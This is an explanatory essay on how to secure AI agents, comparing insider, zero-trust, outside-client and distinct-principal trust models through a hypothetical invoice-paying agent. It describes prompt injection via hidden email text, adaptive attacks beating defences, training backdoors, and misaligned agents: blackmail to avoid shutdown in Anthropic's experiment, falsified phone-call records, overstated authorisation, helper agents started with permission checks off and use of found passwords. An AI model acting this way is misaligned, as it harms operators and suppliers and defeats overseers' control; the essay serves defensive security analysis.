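# Should AI agents be secured as insiders, outside clients or a new category?

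## What an agent's credentials allow, and what a trust model decides

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot might only draft a reply to a customer, while an agent might also look up the order, issue a refund and send the reply. Whoever runs the agent has to decide how much access to other systems it gets and what to check as it works. Companies already give employees fairly wide access and watch for the few who abuse it. They let outside programs in through a narrow interface, without assuming the caller is trustworthy. An agent needs wide access like an employee, but the company has as little assurance about its next action as it has with an outside program, so some security engineers want a separate category for agents.

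### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. A person types an instruction. An ordinary program, called a harness, combines the instruction with standing guidance and a list of available tools, and sends this text, the prompt, to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one instruction, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

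The model only produces text. The harness, or a tool that the harness calls, performs the actions, such as opening a file or contacting a bank. The harness or tool attaches a credential to the outgoing request. A credential is a secret or token, such as a key or password, that proves a principal's identity or right to act. A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. The receiving system gets the request and a valid credential, but usually no information about the text that led to them.

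In a careful design, the credential never appears in the prompt, but many designs are less careful. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find them and use them to gain more access than anyone gave it.

The loop also puts tool output in the same prompt as the instructions. Codex gives each message in the prompt a role, and the roles have an order of priority, but as Bolin explains it, a role indicates how much weight the content should have. The model can get that weighting wrong, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone other than its user or operator. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance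 that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, gives the example of a phishing email containing instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), traces how hostile text can alter a model's reasoning, the altered decision can trigger a tool call, and the call can change something in the outside world that the agent later reads back as fact.

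### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the suppliers' emails and the company ledger, which holds each supplier's bank details, and it can pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval. An email arrives with an ordinary-looking invoice and, beneath it, an instruction in white type on a white background to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number. The agent reads this instruction with the rest of the email, though a human clerk would not see it.

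If the agent acts on the line, it sends a request to the ledger software. The software first performs authentication, checking the credential to establish who is making the request. It then performs authorization, deciding whether that principal may do what it asks. The answer depends on the credential's permission scope, the set of actions and data it covers. The invoice agent seems to need permission to read the supplier mailbox, read the ledger and make payments up to the limit. Under least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs, the agent would have no permission to edit bank details, so the ledger software would reject the request.

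So least privilege would stop this particular change if the company applied it, but companies often don't. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needed only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that could write to any inbox. Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents, even for a careful company. An administrator can list a payroll program's actions in advance because it does the same few things every month, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask readers how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

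Suppliers do change banks, so someone at the company may widen the agent's scope to include those updates. The request in the email then passes both checks, because the credential is genuine and the agent has permission. Basic authentication and authorization don't check what prompted the agent to make the request.

### Whose name goes in the log

Suppose the change goes through, and a week later the supplier phones to ask where its money is. How much of what happened the company can reconstruct depends on how it gave the agent access.

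A company may have lent its agent a clerk's login. The log then wrongly lists the clerk as having changed the bank details at 9:14, and the clerk will have a hard time proving otherwise. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one access token for another. When principal A impersonates principal B, A has B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B" there. The standard allows impersonation to be limited in scope or time. Handing over the clerk's password sets no such limits, so the agent can do whatever the clerk can do, including edits to bank details that its own job doesn't require. NIST points out that running an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account has much the same effect, and that it is a popular way to start because it is convenient.

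A service account is a login for software. If several programs share one called "finance-service", the log shows that software made a change, but perhaps not which program made it or who requested it. NHI Mgmt Group's *Why do shared service accounts break auditability for agent-driven queries?* says that shared accounts combine many people's requests and many agents' actions under a single identity, and that the record of who delegated what is lost.

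The company could also have given the agent its own identity. Jones and colleagues describe this arrangement as delegation, in which one party keeps its own identity while acting as another's representative. A delegation token typically carries information about both parties, so the log can record that the invoice agent acted for the clerk. Some real products keep such records. The security company Red Canary walks through one for a suspicious email that an agent sent on a user's behalf. The record has a separate field for the agent's ID.

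Even then, the logs may not show directly that an agent acted. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, as documented in June 2026, the audit logs did not by default separate agents from other kinds of identity. An agent identity's actions appeared under "service principal", the general label for software. Some agents also have user accounts so that they can work with office software, and their actions appeared as a user's. An investigator needed a second lookup to tell agents from other identities. Microsoft also documents a sign-in event type for agents and newer log fields that give an agent's type, so this gap may be closing.

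Borrowed access seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 85% of whose organisations run agents in production. Organisations could use several methods at once, and 43% relied on shared service accounts, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a piece of software and may or may not be specific to one agent. 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity, and 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The Alliance's second write-up of the survey, *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), reports that only 18% based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the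 survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the general pattern fits what NIST describes from the public comments it received.

If the agent had a separate identity, the company would know that its agent changed the bank details, but not that a line of white text prompted the change. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, then uses the agent's wide privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Because every action ran under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate", and the company is slow to notice. Security engineers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy.

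### Four questions for a trust model

Credentials and logs are machinery. How a company should set them up depends on what it expects to go wrong. A trust model is a set of assumptions about how an actor may fail, with the checks that follow from them. Four questions are enough to describe one:

- What does the company assume about the actor?
- What does it check?
- When does it check?
- What limits the damage if the check fails?

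The company in the example has answered all of these, probably without meaning to. It assumes that the agent will stick to its job, and it checks the credential and the amount at the moment of payment. The $5,000 limit caps the loss on any single invoice but not the number of invoices, so twenty payments of $4,900, each within scope, would total $98,000. The limit also doesn't prevent a change to a supplier's bank details, which moves no money at the time but diverts every later payment to that supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns about systems that evaluate an agent's permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is out of date.

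Security practice offers three established sets of answers, and a fourth is taking shape around agents.

The insider model treats the agent like an employee, with broad access, vetting, divided duties and monitoring. It assumes that most insiders are trustworthy but a few will go wrong, so security depends heavily on detecting those few.

A zero-trust system decides each access request separately and does not trust an agent because of its network location or a past login. An agent that passed every check five minutes ago must pass again before the system grants a new request.

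The outside-client model treats the agent like a stranger calling a public API (an interface through which one program asks another for a service). The API exposes a few narrow operations and enforces limits on them for every caller, so the company doesn't need to judge the caller's character.

Under the distinct-principal model, agents get their own class of identity, with authority delegated from a named person or organisation. A system built this way can check who the agent is acting for and whether that person or organisation had the right to delegate that particular authority.

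Some of these four approaches can be combined. Zero trust determines what a system checks and when, but leaves open whether an agent is more like an insider or an outsider. A company can decide whether to allow each request an agent makes, whether it otherwise treats the agent as staff or as an outside client. If the agent also has its own identity, the company can base each decision on that identity, which is better than relying on an employee's borrowed login.

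The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance draw on all four. They warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat. They want a central policy decision for each request, suggest restricted APIs early in a deployment, and tell developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys. They advise organisations to handle agents within existing security frameworks, and they also observe that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, so a company still has to work out which parts do. In the meantime, they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out an agent that can send $5,000 at a time without approval.

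### An open question in 2026

NIST has not settled the question either. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues wrote a paper for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples out of commercial products. They proposed a project, drawing on NIST's zero-trust guidelines, to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. They asked the public about most of the issues above, including how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone and how to keep tamper-proof logs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on that feedback. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI"), summarizes the comments and invites more. A draft project description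 is still to come.

Booth and colleagues confine the project to enterprise uses, where an organisation can keep more control over its agents and see more of what they do. Their candidates are agents that help staff with everyday tasks, agents that analyse security data, and agents that develop and deploy software. They leave external agents from untrusted sources out of this first effort, though later rounds could cover public-facing agents or agents run by individuals. The invoice agent would therefore fall within the project, but an agent that a supplier sent to the company's billing website would not.

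Their starting point is understandable, because a company issues its own agents' credentials and can revoke them. It has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, NIST notes, and if the customer has shared a password, it may struggle to tell that it is dealing with an agent at all. But who operates an agent is an incomplete guide to risk. The company runs the invoice agent, for example, but a stranger wrote part of its prompt. Booth and colleagues do ask which controls help prevent prompt injection and which limit the harm once it has happened.

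## Stolen, manipulated, misaligned and mistaken agents

Suppose the company lets its invoice agent update suppliers' bank details, and the ledger shows that the agent changed a supplier's account number. Four kinds of failure could have caused this change.

A thief may have stolen the agent's credential by copying its token from a log file, then sent the request straight to the ledger software without the agent taking part. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that thieves can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

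A manipulated agent has valid credentials, but an adversary has steered it, as with the white text in the supplier's email.

The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursued a goal or used a method that its operator would reject, without anyone telling it to. Say the company requires a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details. A payment bounces on Thursday, and the agent has instructions to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. It enters an account number from a years-old email and records a phone call that never took place.

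The agent may instead have made a mistake while trying to help. For example, two suppliers have nearly the same name, one announces a genuine change of bank, and the agent edits the wrong supplier's record.

| Failure | Who means harm | Does the authorization check pass? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | The thief | Yes, for anything the credential covers | A ledger entry with no matching tool call in the agent's own records |
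| Manipulated | Whoever wrote the hostile text | Yes, for anything in the agent's scope | A tool call, with the hostile text earlier in the same prompt |
| Misaligned | No outsider; the fault is in the agent's choice of ends or means | Yes, though the agent may also look for a way around a refusal | A tool call that nobody asked for, perhaps with a false record to cover it |
| Mistaken | Nobody | Yes | A tool call that follows from a misread name, figure or instruction |

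The ledger's log looks the same in every row. To tell the failures apart, the company needs records from the agent's side, including the full prompts, and many companies don't keep those. Even with these records, a misaligned agent can be hard to tell from a mistaken one. It helps to ask whether better information would have prevented the act. An agent that confused two suppliers would have edited the right record if it had noticed the difference. Better information would not have stopped the agent that invented a phone call, because it already had the correct information.

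The authorization check also covers only one request at a time. Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and observes that an agent can cause harm by combining actions that are each permitted. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to read bank details and to email suppliers, so it could email one supplier's bank details to another.

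### The confused deputy

Manipulation is the newest form of a problem that security engineers have known for decades. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), who described an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. It happened in five steps:

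1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected statistics, which it wrote to a file in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too.
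4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. If the compiler rejected all debugging output to SYSX, it would block users who might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. If it rejected only the billing file by name, someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, and no way to tell the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than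 two, and some needed authority over things other than files.

Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries the permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, even if they knew the file's name.

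The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to edit the ledger, and it handles requests from suppliers who lack that authority. But Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. An agent's next action depends on the whole prompt, so no line of code separates the supplier's influence from the company's.

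### Why the database fix does not carry over

Programmers have solved a similar-looking problem in databases. Many websites once pasted visitors' text directly into commands written in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could get the database to run it, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

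The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, argues that a language model has no equivalent of the two channels because it receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data, but David C regards these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The risk from such a model can only be reduced, not removed by a repair like the one possible for Hardy's compiler.

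Without a separate channel for instructions, nobody can guarantee that a model will resist attack, but that doesn't settle how often attacks will succeed. People have no such channel either, and an experienced clerk usually won't obey instructions in a stranger's letter. Training might make a model just as hard to fool, and David C accepts that some techniques do make attacks harder. But a model's good record covers only the attacks that people have tried, so it can't offer the protection that a parameterised query gives against inputs nobody has thought of yet.

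He advises companies to assume that some attacks will get through. If a model can call tools, he says, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He wants ordinary, rule-based software to limit the model's actions, and if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may be a poor use for a language model. For the invoice agent, the company would have to ask whether it would let an anonymous emailer edit its suppliers' bank details.

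### How often manipulation works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading a good record can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but their tests generally used a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence.

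Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. The attacker tries an input, sees how the defended system responds, revises the input and tries again. In some versions software did the revising, and in another more than 500 people took part in a competition. For most of the 12 defences, the success rate rose above 90%:

- Two defences work by wording the prompt so that the user's real request stands out. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.
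- For a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, did little better. Three let through more than 90% and the fourth 71%.
- One defence runs the agent a second time on a harmless request and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. Attacks beat it 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

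Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look hostile. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless messages, which would be a serious nuisance for an agent that reads business email all day.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal writing to the invoice agent would probably lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Still, the human competitors often had little information about the system. As a group, they succeeded every time on a subset of the tests where automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

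Newer models resist attacks much better, at least on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked well across different models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic's general safety filters were on and passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. This seems to have made little difference, since the two models failed at almost the same rate.

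The same document includes a much harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. About 9% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it got through at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic can also run probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With probes on, about 2% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 18 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it got through in only 7 scenarios without probes, so resistance does not simply improve with general ability. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

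Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect attacks in the company's October results. Indirect attacks arrive in outside content such as emails and web pages, and about one in 35 succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank their models. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports on its benchmark page, *FrontierBreach*, that its attacks have succeeded against frontier models from every provider.

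Even the lowest of these rates should worry a company that pays invoices. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand companies for almost nothing, and at a 0.1% success rate, about one company's agent would obey it.

### What counts as "uninstructed"

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" separates manipulated agents from misaligned ones. In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Prompt injection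 counts as instruction, according to a footnote.

The definition depends on where the direction came from, not on motive. The invented phone call would count if the company judged it significant. The mix-up between two suppliers would also count if it broke one of the company's rules, because the agencies do not separate misaligned agents from mistaken ones. The white-text email would not count, because an adversary directed the change. NIST covers adversaries in a separate draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

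Some cases are harder to classify. An adversary may have tampered with a model during training so that it misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger. The company might find nothing suspicious in its mailbox and conclude that the agent was misaligned. Under the agencies' footnote, such a backdoor counts as manipulation because an adversary chose the behaviour, even if that happened long before the company bought the model.

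The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. This is both manipulation and a confused deputy problem, although the instruction came openly from a user. If a well-meaning colleague made the same request, thinking the logs were just taking up space, there would be no adversary, and the colleague might not count as the operator. Under a literal reading of the definition, the deletion could then be "uninstructed" even though somebody asked for it.

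An attacker can also cause harm without telling the agent to do anything harmful. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded. A researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts by arranging the agent's surroundings so that its own reasonable-looking choices led to the harm. Each choice looks like a mistake, but an adversary planned the outcome, so a defender should probably treat the agent as manipulated, though it is less clear whether the adversary "directed" it.

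Whether an agent is misaligned or mistaken can also be disputed. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. The agent misunderstood its orders if it would have left the updates on once somebody explained that the company wanted them, but it was misaligned if it already knew this and turned them off anyway. The logs may not show which of these happened.

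An agent might find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it to finish a job. As in a theft, the password is used without authorization, but no outsider has stolen it. Under the agencies' test, using the password counts as uninstructed, and most operators would object to the method, so "misaligned" fits best.

### Evidence of misalignment

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, is the best-known experiment on misaligned agents. It tested 16 models from several developers, each acting as an email agent at a fictional firm with a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the agent learned from the firm's emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The prompt did not tell the agent to use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and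 DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behavior.

Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The researchers had put the threat and the means of blackmail close together in a few emails and had left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement. A model trained on a lot of fiction might produce blackmail as the obvious next step in the story. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. The experiment does show that a model could choose a seriously harmful act with no attacker involved, even when its goal was harmless.

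Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. It also makes good test results harder to trust, since a model may behave well partly because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

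All of those models are now old, and reports on newer ones describe less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found rare cases of it working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions and resemble the invented phone call more than the blackmail. They served the user's task rather than any separate goal of the model's.

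A rate below 0.01% is low, but agents produce many completions. If each model response counts as one completion, an agent that needs 300 responses per job produces 300,000 over a thousand jobs, and 0.01% of that is 30. An office agent's true rate could be well below 0.01%, or above it, because Anthropic measured its own staff's use and could count only what its monitoring caught. Anthropic also rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

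In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor model released in November, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low. That rating does not cover much smaller harms, such as an agent falsifying a phone record to get an invoice paid, which would still leave the supplier without its money.

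### Which controls depend on the cause

The company can guard against all four failures by checking the change itself. Suppose new bank details take effect only after a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The clerk would then catch a wrong account number whether it came from a thief, white text, an old email or the wrong supplier's letter. This works only if the agent cannot edit the phone number or mark the call as done. The clerk should also check the change in the ledger rather than rely on the agent's summary, since a manipulated or misaligned agent could write a misleading one.

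Narrow permissions and payment limits also work whether an agent is stolen, manipulated, misaligned or mistaken, because they cap what anyone can do with its credential. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, restricting agents' network connections to an approved list where possible, and building ways to stop agents quickly. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a loose permission is not safe to leave in place just because no employee has noticed it.

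Whether other controls work depends on the cause. Replacing the agent's key locks out a thief, but a manipulated agent will misuse the new key too. A stop button halts the agent, but a thief with a copied token can keep using it unless the button also revokes the token. Clearer instructions may prevent mistakes and some misaligned behaviour, but they have no effect on a thief, and an injection is written to override them. Filters on incoming email address only manipulation, and Nasr and colleagues found that they stop mainly unsophisticated attacks.

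Rules enforced by ordinary software outside the model look more promising than filters, since no wording in an email can override them. Some of these defences track which data the agent has read and restrict its actions accordingly. The evidence so far is tentative. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty (2026) reports a result consistent with such rules being harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than detection inside the model, but says the result does not establish this.

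When the supplier phones about its missing payment, the company won't yet know which failure it is dealing with. Before it finds out, it can stop the agent, revoke the credential, freeze payments to recently changed accounts and preserve the prompts and logs. The remaining work depends on the cause. If the credential was stolen, someone has to find where it leaked. If an email manipulated the agent, the same email may be in other mailboxes that agents read. If the agent was misaligned, any other agent with the same model and similar instructions needs checking. If it mixed up two suppliers, someone should look for other pairs with similar names.

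## The agent as an insider

A clerk who can edit suppliers' bank details can also misuse that power, and companies have long had ways of limiting the risk. The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University has studied such cases since 2001. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for a person who has or had authorized access to important assets to use that access in a way that harms the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally".

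The last word extends the definition to unwitting insiders, such as a clerk who changes an account number because a fraudster sent a convincing letter. Manipulated, misaligned and mistaken agents would all count as insider threats if the definition covered software. A thief with a copied token would not count, because nobody authorized the thief.

But the definition covers only individuals. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that most US government rules on insiders also refer to persons or personnel, although AI models are now used on classified military networks. They call the risk from these models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose, and want the government to adapt its insider programs to cover both. The comparison holds for the damage an insider can do, because a wrong account number diverts the same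 payment whoever entered it. It is less convincing for the controls, some of which depend on how people think and what they have to lose.

### What an insider-threat program does

Gardner and colleagues recommend 22 practices, many of which are forms of six controls: vetting, need-to-know access, separation of duties, monitoring, deterrence and removal of access.

Employers vet applicants before trusting them, checking their identity, criminal record and work history. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, find only loose equivalents for AI. They compare a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. A model has no criminal record, though they suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep one. However, a company can test an agent on thousands of trial emails before deploying it, which is far more testing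 than a job applicant would accept.

Most known human insiders became threats after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. An agent can also change after it starts work, for example if the vendor updates the model or staff edit the standing instructions. Chu describes how a hostile document from a routine web search could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests for such attacks that build up across sessions. The company would therefore need to repeat its tests after every change of model or instructions and inspect the agent's stored memory.

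Need-to-know access is least privilege applied to staff. Companies tend to lose track of it because employees who change roles often keep their old permissions. Gardner and colleagues advise auditing permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. That is probably too infrequent for an agent, since someone may grant it another permission each time a task fails. Martin and Mercer add that an AI insider might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise. Such a request is hard to refuse because the claim will often be true. Agents are easier to restrict than staff in one respect. An agent can request access to each supplier's record separately all day, with permissions that expire after each task, while a clerk would soon complain.

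Separation of duties means dividing a job so that no one person can complete a harmful act alone.

Monitoring starts with a record of what staff normally do, so that the company can investigate anything unusual. Employers have to balance this against their employees' privacy. They can record more of what an agent does, including every prompt and tool call, though the prompts may contain suppliers' personal data. If something goes wrong, they can also rerun the prompt on the same model to see whether it produces the same result. But agents are harder to stop in time because they work faster. A clerk might need an afternoon to change forty account numbers, which gives a supervisor time to notice, while an agent could do it in a few minutes. An alarm that someone reads the next morning is little use unless the software also holds the changes until then.

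Deterrence works on people who have something to lose. An agent has no salary or career, so a threat of dismissal in its prompt is just more text. The threat might even do harm, since some models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment acted to prevent their replacement. Martin and Mercer would instead deter outsiders, by convincing criminals that the company will catch and expose any attempt to manipulate its agents. Gardner and colleagues also recommend positive incentives, such as good support at work. The nearest equivalent for an agent may be permission to abandon an impossible task. An invoice agent that can report "I could not reach this supplier" has less reason to invent a phone call.

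Removing a departing employee's access is simple in principle, because the company closes their accounts and collects their keys. With an agent, the company also has to cancel outstanding tokens and scheduled jobs, and stop any helper agents it started. If the company then sets up a new agent with the same model and instructions, it has in effect reinstated the old one.

### The argument for insider controls

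The case for treating agents as insiders has four steps:

1. Useful agents need deep access to a company's systems.
2. A perimeter, meaning a barrier such as a firewall between the company's systems and the outside world, cannot keep out an actor that already has deep access.
3. Companies developed insider controls for actors of this kind.
4. Insider controls therefore suit agents.

Shlegeris (2025), in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, makes a version of this argument about agents that work inside AI companies. He compares Facebook's users with its engineers. Users get a few functions, and automatic rules are supposed to protect everyone's private messages whatever a user types. Engineers need to change the system itself, so colleagues review their code and approve sensitive commands. He has the impression that security staff at AI companies expect to treat agents mostly like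 users, having them work through small, locked-down systems. He suspects, but isn't sure, that this won't work, because an agent that does an engineer's job will need an engineer's access. Google DeepMind seems to have reached a similar view. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), it treats its internal agents as potential insider threats in its June 2026 roadmap.

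One objection to step 1 is that a company can divide the work among several agents. A reader who replied to Shlegeris suggests having one agent write code in an isolated environment, others review it, and others control access to sensitive data, so that no single agent needs deep access. The same reader doubts that companies will do this, because one agent with all the permissions is cheaper and easier to build and will probably work better. That is a prediction about companies' incentives, and it doesn't show that the work can't be divided. Step 1 seems right for an agent that maintains a large software system, where nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. It is much weaker for the invoice agent, which performs only a few operations on one ledger.

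Step 2 is true but limited. The invoice agent is already inside the company's firewall, and it brings in strangers' text when it reads suppliers' emails. But a company can also build barriers within its own systems. Shlegeris notes that companies protect themselves from their own engineers partly by giving them administrative tools that offer only known, safe actions. So a company can treat an agent as an insider and still restrict it in much the same way as an outsider.

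Martin and Mercer want AI developers to learn from insider controls, but they admit that many established practices have little evidence behind them, even when used on people. The CERT program has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents, but in each one a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. These cases show how insiders who were caught behaved, but not how many escaped notice or how often a control prevented harm. This lack of evidence weakens step 3, though some controls need less evidence than others. A personality test is useful only if personality predicts betrayal, whereas a bank's computer can refuse a payment with only one signature whatever the employee's motives.

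The conclusion also assumes that agents resemble employees in the ways that matter. Agents respond differently to dismissal and, as in the blackmail experiment, may behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic cautions that a simulated workplace never perfectly matches a real one. People behave better under observation too, but an employer sees them over years of ordinary work.

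A company can collect far more evidence about an agent than about any employee, because it can run thousands of trials on an agent but not on a clerk. If 3,000 independent and realistic trials produce no failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 0.1%. With full logs, it can also compare the agent's behaviour at work with its behaviour in the trials, which would expose at least some models that behave well only in tests. But the 0.1% limit applies only to the kinds of email in the trials, and a fraudster will try to write a different kind.

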